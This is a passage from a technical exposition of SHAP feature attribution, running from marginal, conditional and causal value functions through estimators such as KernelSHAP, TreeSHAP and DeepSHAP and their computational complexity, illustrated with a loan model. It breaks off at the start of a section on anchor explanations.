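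The argument is sound for questions about the program. But a marginal score doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant earned more, because a real rise in income might also improve the applicant's credit history.

### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version also has a drawback. To calculate v(I) = 52 in the new population, we had to score applicants with a high income and a poor history, but that population has none. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes this objection to Frye and colleagues, who call such inputs "impossible data points".

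*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which almost every altered input is impossible. A model has three features, and the third is the product of the other two. If SHAP keeps the first two and takes the third from another row of the data, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's output on them is an extrapolation, but SHAP still uses it to explain an ordinary prediction. Relying on unrealistic inputs also leaves explanations open to deliberate manipulation.

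Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimation method, to allow for dependent features. Whether the marginal scores are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score equals its coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, however strongly the features are correlated. Marginal scores are wrong as estimates of conditional scores, but Janzing and colleagues would object to estimating conditional scores at all.

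A second loan model makes it easier to see what is at stake. Suppose the lender replaces the original with this one:

score = 10 + 60I + 4C

The new model ignores credit history. In the population where income and history always match, it gives every applicant the same output as the old model. The marginal scores change from 17.5, 12.5 and 2 to 30, 0 and 2, correctly showing that the new model does not use history. The conditional scores stay at 15, 15 and 2 because they depend only on the model's outputs for applicants who exist, and those outputs are identical. The marginal scores differ between the two models only because they also use outputs that no applicant receives.

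Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on how the applicants might change. If some applicants next year have a high income and a poor history, the two models will treat them differently, and a lender would want to know. If that combination is impossible, as some combinations are when one feature is calculated from two others, the difference has no practical effect.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. Besides the problem of unread features, they note that conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst lists, a problem that is easy to run into by accident. In the original population, income and credit history are independent and score 21.25 and 16.25. If a column that copies income is added, the conditional scores become 10 for income, 10 for its copy and 17.5 for credit history. History now has the highest score, and the two income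 columns together have 20 points instead of 21.25, although the predictions have not changed. Two fairness reviews of one model could disagree for this reason if one listed both a protected characteristic and a feature perfectly correlated with it, while the other listed only one of the two. Marginal scores avoid this problem as long as the model does not read the extra column.

### Does the choice depend on the question?

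Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the question. They say marginal scores suit questions about a particular model, while conditional scores suit questions about the world that the data describe, and they support each claim with an experiment.

One experiment used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub data to predict whether borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP score, then the top-ranked features were set to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal SHAP scores than by conditional ones.

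This result is almost inevitable because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal score, so the test in effect compares marginal scores with themselves. It confirms that conditional scores are a poor guide to editing a model's inputs, but it can't show that they are a poor guide for an applicant, who cannot set their age to the average and whose other features may change when one does.

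To test how well the scores describe the world, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because a true gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlated neighbours. Sundararajan and Najmi object to crediting features the model doesn't use, but here it helps. Part of the advantage comes from the choice of model, though. The elastic net, which is more common for this kind of data, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so even marginal scores share the credit.

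A fairness reviewer may reasonably want both the marginal score, to check whether the model uses a protected characteristic directly, and the conditional score, to check whether its predictions vary with that characteristic even if it doesn't. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features of 25,535 Americans, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, its marginal score was zero but its conditional score was clearly not. They suggest using conditional scores to detect models that rely on a protected characteristic through proxies, though they admit that correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

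More recent evidence suggests that poorly estimated conditional scores can be less accurate than marginal ones, even when there is a good argument for using them. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) explained two neural networks that predict patients' survival from repeated visits. Measurements from successive visits are strongly linked, which seems to favour conditional scores. On synthetic data with known reference scores, their conditional estimates had half the error of the marginal ones for one network (0.0032 against 0.0064) but twice the error for the other (0.0273 against 0.0135). Their method assumes that the links over time are linear, and they suspect that the second network hadn't learned such links. They also tested explanations by replacing important features with background values, and acknowledge that this test favours marginal scores, for much the same reason as in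 the LendingClub experiment.

The people who read the explanations may not benefit from either version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed their eight variants to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No variant reliably made their decisions more accurate. But conditional scores raised their confidence, with the odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.6 times those with no explanation.

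The distinction between model and data resolves much of the dispute, but not all of it. An applicant who asks what to change is asking a causal question, which is different from asking how the program responds to edited fields or which features tend to go together.

### Causal variants

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the average over people who share the known values with an average after an intervention that sets those values. Unlike the intervention in Janzing and colleagues' argument, this one takes place in the world, so the other features may change as a result. This requires assumptions about what causes what.

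Suppose that in the population where income and history always match, a high income causes the clean history. Raising someone's income then also gives them a clean history, so v(I) is 72, as in the conditional version. Cleaning up the history doesn't change income, so v(H) is 47, as in the marginal version. The scores are then 27.5 for income, 2.5 for history and 2 for time at the address. If a third factor, such as steady employment, causes both instead, changing either feature doesn't change the other, so the causal scores equal the marginal ones.

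Kumar and colleagues describe another variant, proposed by Frye and colleagues, that averages only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. With conditional values, and with income always arriving before history, income gets all 30 points and history gets none. These asymmetric scores violate the symmetry axiom, so the standard uniqueness theorem no longer applies, but a redundant effect no longer takes credit from its cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) advocates asymmetric scores for gene data.

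The two variants change income's score from 17.5 to 27.5 or 30 because of a causal assumption. The data cannot confirm that assumption, since a population in which income and history always match looks the same whichever causes the other. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. It seems fairer to attribute it to the question being asked, because advice on what to change requires causal knowledge, which conditional and marginal scores don't supply either.

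### Background data

Marginal scores also depend on the population that supplies the replacement values for withheld features. Income's marginal score fell from 21.25 with the independent population to 17.5 with the linked one, although the model and the applicant were the same.

An analyst can use this deliberately. Take a refused applicant from the original population, with a low income, a clean history and a long time at the address. The score is 24. The analyst could compare this applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones, all of whom have a high income and a clean history:

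| Background data | Base value | I | H | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 34.5 | −21.25 | 8.75 | 2 | 24 |
| Approved applicants | 72 | −50 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

The upper row shows why the applicant scores below average, and the clean history counts in the applicant's favour. The lower row shows why the applicant scores below those who got a loan. A clean history contributes nothing there because every approved applicant has one, and low income accounts for more than the full 48-point shortfall. The lower row is probably more useful to someone who has just been refused. Only the marginal version can produce it, because no approved applicant has a low income and the conditional average would have no one to include.

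Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a SHAP variant that uses only background cases with chosen model outputs. It concentrated the scores on fewer features than any other variant. Participants found it less clear than average, although many researchers assume that explanations focused on fewer features are easier to read. Small changes to the input also altered its scores considerably.

A single baseline offers even more control. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that copies a refused applicant's values for features the applicant can't change, such as age. These features then score zero, and the whole gap between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's is divided among features the applicant can change, such as education. The model may still penalise age heavily, so this kind of explanation is suitable for advising the applicant but not for auditing the model.

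Chen, Covert and colleagues show that scores computed with an all-zero baseline depend on arbitrary coding choices. In their example, being male gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. The same problem affects the loan model. If the lender recorded "moved recently" instead of "long at address", our first applicant's value would be 0, matching the baseline, and the feature's score would drop from 4 to 0. A baseline of averages avoids the coding problem, but it may describe someone who is half male and half female.

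Other disagreements about background data are about what counts as a fair comparison. In a model that adds two features, the one whose value is further from its mean gets the higher marginal score, even if both have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it sensible because an unusual value does more to explain an unusual output.

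### Estimating conditional scores

Computing conditional scores requires estimating the model's average output for every set of known features, which means 1,024 averages for ten features and 16,384 for fourteen. One approach estimates each average by predicting the model's output from only the known features. Using a separate regression for each set works well, but training so many has been slow.

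Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to speed up the computation. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so a single network can handle every set of features.

The true conditional scores of real data are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S), averaged over sets and instances. On a dataset of abalone, a kind of shellfish, with seven physical measurements whose average correlation is 0.89, the error was about 1.1 with TabPFN and 8.7 when the estimate assumed independence, as the marginal version does. Marginal values should not be used in place of conditional ones when correlations are this strong.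 On a version of the dataset with one more feature, TabPFN had a 3.3% lower error than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though it ran on a GPU and the older method ran on a CPU.

The gains are smaller for models whose output changes in steps, such as those built from decision trees. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based estimates in these cases, which is fair for their census dataset. On their wine dataset, however, its best error was 0.129, against 0.071 for a random forest. They recommend choosing an estimator that resembles the model being explained. This is sensible, but the conditional score then depends on both models, and an error in the estimator can be mistaken for a property of the model being explained. The computation is also still slow. For the census dataset, with 14 features and 162 predictions to explain,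 they put the time at three days, compared with 35.

Analysts would also like to know how uncertain the estimates are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that shapr, a software package with many conditional estimators, does not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper provides such intervals for a global measure of a feature's importance, but not for the scores of a single prediction.

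### What to report with the scores

A reader can't recover any of these choices from the scores alone. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Three items define the question: the model and output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or background data. Four describe the method: the value function, how it samples sets of features, which axioms hold, and the size of any approximation error. The other three cover evidence: a check that the scores change when someone scrambles the model or its training data, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. The checklist is not an agreed standard. Anchors involve some of the same choices, since they also test a model on altered inputs.

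For tree-based models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal scores by default and discussing conditional scores when the correlation is meaningful, for example when one column is a function of another. Their sample report on a credit-risk model with 14 features states that the scores explain the probability of default, that the value function is marginal, and that the background data are 1,000 training records. It also discloses a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, and warns that marginal scores understate the joint effect of the two. Disclosing the correlation is useful, but the warning is not true of correlated features in general. In the linked loan population, income and history together receive 30 points under both value functions, and only the split between them differs.

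A short report on that applicant could state that the SHAP scores explain the 74 points, not the approval. It could add that the scores use the marginal value function, with all four kinds of applicant as background data, and have no sampling error. It could also warn that income and credit history always match in this population, so whenever SHAP withholds one and keeps the other, half of the inputs it tests describe applicants who do not exist.

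## The cost of computing SHAP scores

The loan model has three features, so its exact SHAP scores require only eight values of v. Each extra feature doubles the number, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. Under the marginal value function, each v(S) is also an average over the background data, so 100 background rows mean 100 model calls per set. The table shows the cost of one exact explanation at a million model calls a second:

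| Features | Sets | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 30 hours |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

The last figure is about 300 million times the age of the universe. Software therefore estimates the scores for a black box from a sample of the sets. For a few kinds of model, such as decision trees, it can use the model's internal structure to compute exact scores quickly.

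Researchers usually compare estimators by the number of evaluations of v they need. One evaluation calculates v for one set, which may take many model calls.

### Permutation sampling

A SHAP score is a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of those orders instead.

The values of v at the start and end are the same for every order, so each order after the first requires n − 1 new evaluations. With 100 features, 1,000 orders take about 99,000 evaluations. The estimated scores add up to the full gap even after a single order, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

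Income contributes 17.5 points in half of the orders and 25 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3.75. The standard error of its score is 0.375 after 100 random orders and about 0.19 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

Following each order with its reverse usually improves the estimates and takes little extra computation. If income comes before credit history in one order, it comes after it in the other, so any such pair gives exactly 21.25, 16.25 and 2 for the loan applicant. A pair gives exact scores only when no interaction involves more than two features. Chen and colleagues call the general idea antithetic sampling and cite a comparison in which it did nearly as well as the best of several more complicated schemes.

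Štrumbelj and Kononenko's original method samples orders separately for each feature. This takes about twice as many evaluations, and the scores need not add up, but the method can take more samples for features whose contributions vary more. In the loan model, time at the address always contributes 2 points, so sampling it repeatedly adds no information.

Chen and colleagues found that such adaptive sampling helps when there are many features. They tested several estimators on models built from 100 decision trees. An antithetic version of KernelSHAP, described below, converged fastest with 10 and 79 features, while the adaptive methods converged fastest with 280. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant features to the 10-feature dataset, the adaptive methods also slowed down the least, probably because they soon stopped sampling features that contributed nothing.

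### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the 2017 SHAP paper, estimates all the scores together by fitting a linear model. Like LIME, it switches features on and off and fits a weighted regression to the results. It looks for the scores φ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(S) · [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ ]²

The outer sum runs over every set S except the empty set and the full set, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The scores must also satisfy the sum constraint, which is that they add up to v(all) − v(none). The weight, known as the Shapley kernel, is

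w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. For the empty and full sets the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The fit therefore has to match v exactly at both ends, and this is where the sum constraint comes from.

With three features, a set of one has the weight 2 / (3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3, and a set of two has the weight 2 / (3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3. All six sets count equally, so we can do the regression for the loan applicant by hand. Knowing only the high income raises v by 17.5, which suggests a score of 17.5 for income. Knowing only the other two features raises v by 14.5, and since the three scores must add up to 39.5, this suggests 25 for income. The other features work the same way:

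| Feature | Suggested by the feature alone | Suggested by the other two | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 17.5 | 39.5 − 14.5 = 25 | 21.25 |
| H | 12.5 | 39.5 − 19.5 = 20 | 16.25 |
| C | 2 | 39.5 − 37.5 = 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, the value that best fits two suggested values is their midpoint. The midpoints already add up to 39.5, so they satisfy the constraint and are the SHAP scores.

The weights are equal only because the example has so few features. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five, and the same weight as a set of nine because the kernel is symmetric. LIME's weights instead shrink as more features are switched off. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley kernel is the one that makes the regression return SHAP scores.

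KernelSHAP fits its regression to a sample of sets, because using every set would save no computation. Each evaluation helps to estimate every score. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100. It needed fewer evaluations than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling to reach the same accuracy. The tests used a version of KernelSHAP that pushes small scores towards zero, which reduces random error but introduces some bias.

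### Getting more accuracy from each evaluation

KernelSHAP used a rule of thumb to choose which sets to sample. It draws sets in proportion to their weight in the regression, which favours very small and very large sets. With 100 features, nearly a fifth of the sampled sets have either one feature or 99. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced this rule with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. Calculating leverage scores normally requires going through all the data, which here means 2ⁿ sets, but Musco and Witter proved that in this regression the leverage score of a set S is 1 / C(n, |S|). Sampling by leverage therefore only requires picking a size from 1 to n − 1 at random, then picking a random set of that size.

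Leverage SHAP has a guarantee that its regression error is very likely to be close to the smallest possible when the number of evaluations is roughly proportional to n log n. The resulting error in the scores depends on how well a sum of separate feature effects can match v. If the match is perfect, the method recovers the scores exactly. Strong interactions between features make both Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP less accurate.

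Musco and Witter measured error as the sum of the squared errors in the scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. The true scores came from TreeSHAP, an exact method for tree models. The table gives the average error over 100 runs with ten evaluations per feature.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
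| NHANES (a health survey) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On average, Leverage SHAP roughly halves the error of the library's KernelSHAP, but the library's version improves on basic KernelSHAP by more. The library's version evaluates the complement of each sampled set and avoids drawing the same set twice. In Musco and Witter's tests, using complements cut the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more. An analyst who writes a simple KernelSHAP from the formula alone will miss most of the available improvement in accuracy.

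Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a flexible model f, rather than a linear one, to the sampled values of v. They calculate the exact Shapley values of f and use sampling only to estimate those of the difference, v − f. Because Shapley values are additive, the sum of the two results estimates the Shapley values of v. In the loan model, suppose f captured the separate effects of 17.5, 12.5 and 2 points but missed the interaction. The difference v − f is then 7.5 points when income and history are both known, and zero otherwise. Sampling has to divide only these 7.5 points, 3.75 to each feature, so its estimates can be off by much less than if it worked with values of v as high as 74.

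The most accurate version, Tree MSR, uses a set of decision trees as f, because exact Shapley values are quick to calculate for trees. It was compared with other estimators on eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature. Each evaluation was one model call, because there was a single reference input. The last column is the square root of the average error, which puts it on the same scale as the scores.

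| Estimator | Average squared error | Error relative to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (SHAP library) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP library) | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Adult, Tree MSR had about a thirtieth of the error of Leverage SHAP. On a real estate dataset it did slightly worse, though both errors were negligible. Its largest advantage, a factor of nearly 300, was on NHANES. But for NHANES and the other datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which a set of trees should be unusually good at imitating. The Adult result is more convincing because that model was a neural network. With very few model evaluations to train its trees on, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

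A related approach adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that this larger fit can still recover the Shapley values. In the loan model, adding one term for income and history together would make the regression match v perfectly. For a model with 100 features, however, including every pair means fitting 5,050 terms instead of 100. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. Extra terms are therefore most worthwhile when model calls are slow enough to take up most of the running time, or when the analyst has a good idea of which features interact.

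An organisation that has to explain thousands of predictions may care more about the total computation. FastSHAP, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues review, trains a separate neural network to output SHAP scores directly, so each explanation then takes a single run of that network. Training the network takes a lot of computation, though. The scores are also only as accurate as the network, and retraining it can change them.

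### Sampling error and confidence intervals

Sampling error can change which feature appears most important. In the loan model, credit history gets a larger contribution than income, 20 points against 17.5, whenever income is added first. A single random order therefore ranks the two features incorrectly half of the time. With 100 random orders, an incorrect ranking is very unlikely, since the true gap of 5 points is more than six times its standard error of 0.75.

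Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports sampled scores also discuss whether the scores have converged. Some software keeps sampling until the largest standard error falls below a threshold. They note that the ranking can still change after that if two scores are close, so they suggest stopping only when more sampling is very unlikely to change it.

A standard error calculated from repeated orders leaves out the error from the background data. The loan scores have a standard deviation of about 23 points across applicants, so if the lender estimates the average from 100 randomly chosen applicants, the base value has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The three SHAP scores must add up to 74 minus the base value, so their sum has the same standard error. This is about six times the standard error of 0.375 that income's score has after 100 orders, and sampling more orders does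 not reduce it. An analyst can avoid this error by treating the 100 applicants themselves as the comparison group, but must then disclose that choice.

Analysts also average the absolute or squared SHAP scores of many people to measure a feature's overall importance. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed confidence intervals for both averages, which they say nobody had done before. Their SHAP scores explain the true average outcome for people with given features, which has to be estimated from data, rather than a fitted model's predictions. A lender could use the intervals to judge how much income matters for predicting default in the population, but not how much its own model relies on income.

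Any error in a fitted model biases the average of its SHAP scores. An ordinary confidence interval would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than one over the square root of the sample size, which is not achievable in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main effect of the model's errors. For the average absolute score, they also replace the absolute value's sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory fails, with a smooth curve that gets closer to the corner as the sample grows.

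Their method assumes that mixing the features of two randomly chosen people gives a combination that could occur in the population. This assumption would fail in the population where income and credit history always match. For a single person's score, they cite a method by Miftachov and colleagues that gives intervals. That method needs more data for the same precision and assumes that the scores vary smoothly with the features.

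### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling sets. A tree applies a series of tests to each input until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A small tree can represent the lender's decision by testing income first and then, if income is high, credit history. Only applicants who pass both tests reach the leaf marked "approved".

To calculate marginal scores, TreeSHAP compares the applicant with one background row at a time and works through the leaves. Only features on the path to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches it. Suppose the applicant passes a of these features' tests that the background row fails, and fails b that the background row passes. A mixed input reaches the leaf only if it takes the a features from the applicant and the b features from the background row. If the leaf's output is y, each of the a features gets

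y · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

because this is y times the probability that, in a random order, the feature arrives after the other a − 1 features and before all b. Each of the b features gets −y · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for the same kind of reason. If both inputs fail some test on the path, no mixture can reach the leaf and it contributes nothing.

For our applicant, only the "approved" leaf matters, since the other leaves have an output of 0. The scores against the four kinds of background applicant are:

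| Background applicant | I | H |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income, clean history | 1 | 0 |
| High income, poor history | 0 | 1 |
| High income, clean history | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These averages match the exact scores for the decision. For a model that adds up many trees, additivity lets TreeSHAP add up the scores from each tree. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. Chen and colleagues call the result remarkable because, given the background data, the scores have neither bias nor random error.

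TreeSHAP also has a path-dependent mode, which needs no background data. When a tree tests a withheld feature, this mode follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. For a tree with L leaves and depth D, the running time is proportional to LD². An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 4 takes on the order of 25,000 steps, regardless of how many features the data contain.

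The path-dependent mode is meant to approximate conditional scores, but its answer depends on how the tree is arranged. Suppose that 50 of 100 past applicants had a high income, and 40 of those 50 also had a clean history. Of the 50 with a low income, 10 had a clean history. The lender could test income first or history first, and both trees would make the same decisions. The applicant with a high income and a clean history gets these scores:

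| Method | Base value | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional, calculated exactly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent, income tested first | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, history tested first | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference arises when only one feature is known. In the tree that tests income first, a known high income leads to the branch where 80% of past applicants had a clean history, so v(I) = 0.8, which is the correct conditional value. If only the clean history is known, the tree still splits on income first. Half of all past applicants had a high income, so v(H) = 0.5. The correct conditional value is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 applicants with a clean history had a high income, but the income split is weighted without using the history.

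In this example, the path-dependent mode makes one feature look three times as important as the other, although both play the same role in the decision and the data. Trained trees often contain such arbitrary choices, especially when features are correlated. Readers therefore need to know which TreeSHAP mode produced the scores.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is a fast way to approximate SHAP scores for neural networks. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the instance and on a reference input, and records the values inside the network each time. For each unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input to get a multiplier. It then combines the multipliers backward through the layers, much as the chain rule combines derivatives, to assign part of the change in the final output to each feature.

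Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version used the average input as the reference. This gives SHAP scores if the features are independent and the network is linear, but a linear network has little need for such a method. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* instead used many reference inputs and averaged the resulting scores, so choosing the reference no longer requires treating the whole network as linear. The multipliers are still approximate because each one treats its unit as linear between the reference input and the input being explained.

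The approximation can fail on the loan model's joint term, 30IH. A network can compute this term in more than one way using a ReLU, the most common kind of unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. One network feeds the unit I + H − 1 and multiplies the result by 30. Another feeds it 2I + H − 2 and also multiplies by 30. Both produce 30 when income and history are both 1, and 0 in the other three cases. For an applicant who has both, compared with one who has neither, the SHAP scores for income and history are 15 each in both networks. DeepSHAP gives 15 each for the first network but 20 and 10 for the second, because income has twice the weight in the unit's input. The scores still add up to 30, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

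In return, DeepSHAP is fast. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network and the number of reference inputs. In one test, a neural network extracted features from images of digits, and a set of decision trees used them to classify the images. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP and other black-box methods. Hiding the pixels with the highest DeepSHAP scores changed the prediction more than hiding those with the highest KernelSHAP scores, and about as much as hiding those scored highest by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method.

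Passing scores backwards also works when different companies own parts of a model. In a simulated example, a bank's model used a fraud score and a credit score from two other firms. A black-box method would need access to all three models. With DeepSHAP, the bank calculates how much each score contributed and sends each firm the figure for its score, which the firm then divides among its own inputs. The firms have to agree on reference applicants but can keep their models secret. The paper recommends DeepSHAP for debugging and finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running an exact method to completion where possible, or using a model simple enough to read.

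### Which models allow fast exact scores

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP scores quickly for tree models, but for many other models the computation is #P-hard. This means that a fast method for computing the scores would also give a fast method for every problem of counting solutions, such as counting how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs a yes/no model accepts. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for such counting problems.

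The link to counting follows from local accuracy. In the loan model, the SHAP scores for the decision add up to 0.75 and the prediction is 1, so the base value is 0.25. Since the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender approves two of them. Anyone who could quickly compute exact SHAP scores for a complicated yes/no model could count its accepted inputs in the same way.

The table combines results from several papers. Baseline scores are marginal scores with one background row, so they are fast to compute wherever marginal scores are.

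| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast if features are independent |
| Decision tree, or a sum of trees | fast | fast if features are independent |
| Additive model, numerical output | fast if each feature has few values | fast if features are also independent |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | fast | fast if features are independent |
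| Tensor train | fast | fast if features are independent |
| Binarized neural network, fixed width | fast | fast if features are independent |
| Additive model, yes/no output | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Binarized neural network, fixed depth | hard | hard |
| Single sigmoid neuron | hard | hard |
| Tensor network in general | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Independence matters so much in the last column because conditional scores can be hard to compute when features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is true even for a model that just outputs one of its features, though its marginal scores take one subtraction. They also proved that computing the scores is hard for a single sigmoid neuron, which is the same as a logistic regression. Its output is a simple function of a weighted sum, but averaging that output over all inputs is hard.

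Arenas and colleagues found a fast method for computing SHAP scores on deterministic and decomposable circuits. In these logic circuits, the parts joined by "and" share no features, and the alternatives joined by "or" can never both be true. Probabilities can therefore be multiplied at each "and" and added at each "or". Decision trees can be rewritten as circuits of this kind.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) extended the results on fast computation to a much broader class of models. A tensor network stores a huge table, here the model's output for every possible input, as many small tables that are multiplied together. In a tensor train, the small tables form a chain. Marzouk and colleagues proved that marginal scores are fast to compute when both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains, and that using many processors in parallel can make the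 computation much faster still. Decision trees, sums of trees and linear models can all be converted to tensor trains.

They also used tensor trains to study binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal values can only be +1 or −1. Limiting the width, the number of units per layer, makes SHAP scores for these networks easier to compute, but without that limit the problem is hard even with one hidden layer. Converting a network to a tensor train takes time proportional to R^W times a fixed power of the network's other dimensions, where W is the width and R reflects how many inputs a unit needs before it switches on. With R = 10, the first factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10⁵⁰ for a width of 50, so the result is little help for networks of ordinary size.

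The choice of output can also determine whether SHAP scores are feasible to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If the output is the total, each SHAP score depends on only one feature and is easy to calculate. But if the model turns the total into a yes/no decision, the cut-off makes the features interact and the problem becomes #P-hard. An exception that matters for credit scoring is when every feature has a few possible values and adds a small whole number of points. A program can then count how many combinations lead to each total, which makes the scores for the decision fast to compute.

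The two 2025 papers disagree about ensembles of decision trees. Bassan and colleagues list exact SHAP scores as #P-hard for these ensembles even when the output is a number, while Marzouk and colleagues prove that the scores can be computed quickly. Marzouk and colleagues are right about ensembles that add up the outputs of their trees, because each score for the ensemble is the sum of the scores for the trees. For ensembles that take a vote or apply a cut-off, one would expect exact scores to be hard to compute.

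These results concern exact scores for the worst model in each class, and they don't rule out good estimates. If a model outputs 0 or 1, no feature can change the output by more than 1 in any order. After 10,000 random orders, the standard error of each marginal score is therefore at most 0.01, for any model and any number of features. If a new background row is drawn for each order, each step needs only one model call. For 100 features, that is about a million model calls, or one second at the speed assumed at the start of this section.

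An error of 0.01 is small next to a score of 0.375 but 100 times as large as a score of 0.0001. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small percentage error in the scores is NP-hard in general, so sampling cannot reliably distinguish a tiny score from zero. Sampling also doesn't solve the problem of computing conditional scores with dependent features, because v(S) is hard to work out even for a single set.

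## What an anchor is and what it promises

An anchor is a rule under which the model's output almost always stays the same. Its precision measures how reliably the output stays the same, and its coverage measures how many inputs the rule applies to.

### Rules, precision and coverage

A predicate is a condition on one feature, such as "income is high" or "age is between 28 and 37". A rule A is a set of predicates joined by "and". A(z) is 1 if the input z meets every predicate in A, and 0 otherwise. A rule can explain the instance x only if A(x) is 1.

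To test a rule, the method needs altered inputs, which come from a perturbation distribution D. D(z | A) is the distribution of altered inputs that meet the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues then define the two figures:

- prec(A) is the probability that f(z) = f(x) when z comes from D(z | A).
- cov(A) is the probability that A(z) = 1 when z comes from D.

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, a threshold that the user chooses. A rule that lists every value of the instance always qualifies, because only the instance meets it, but it is useless for any other input. The method therefore looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that are precise enough:

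maximise cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

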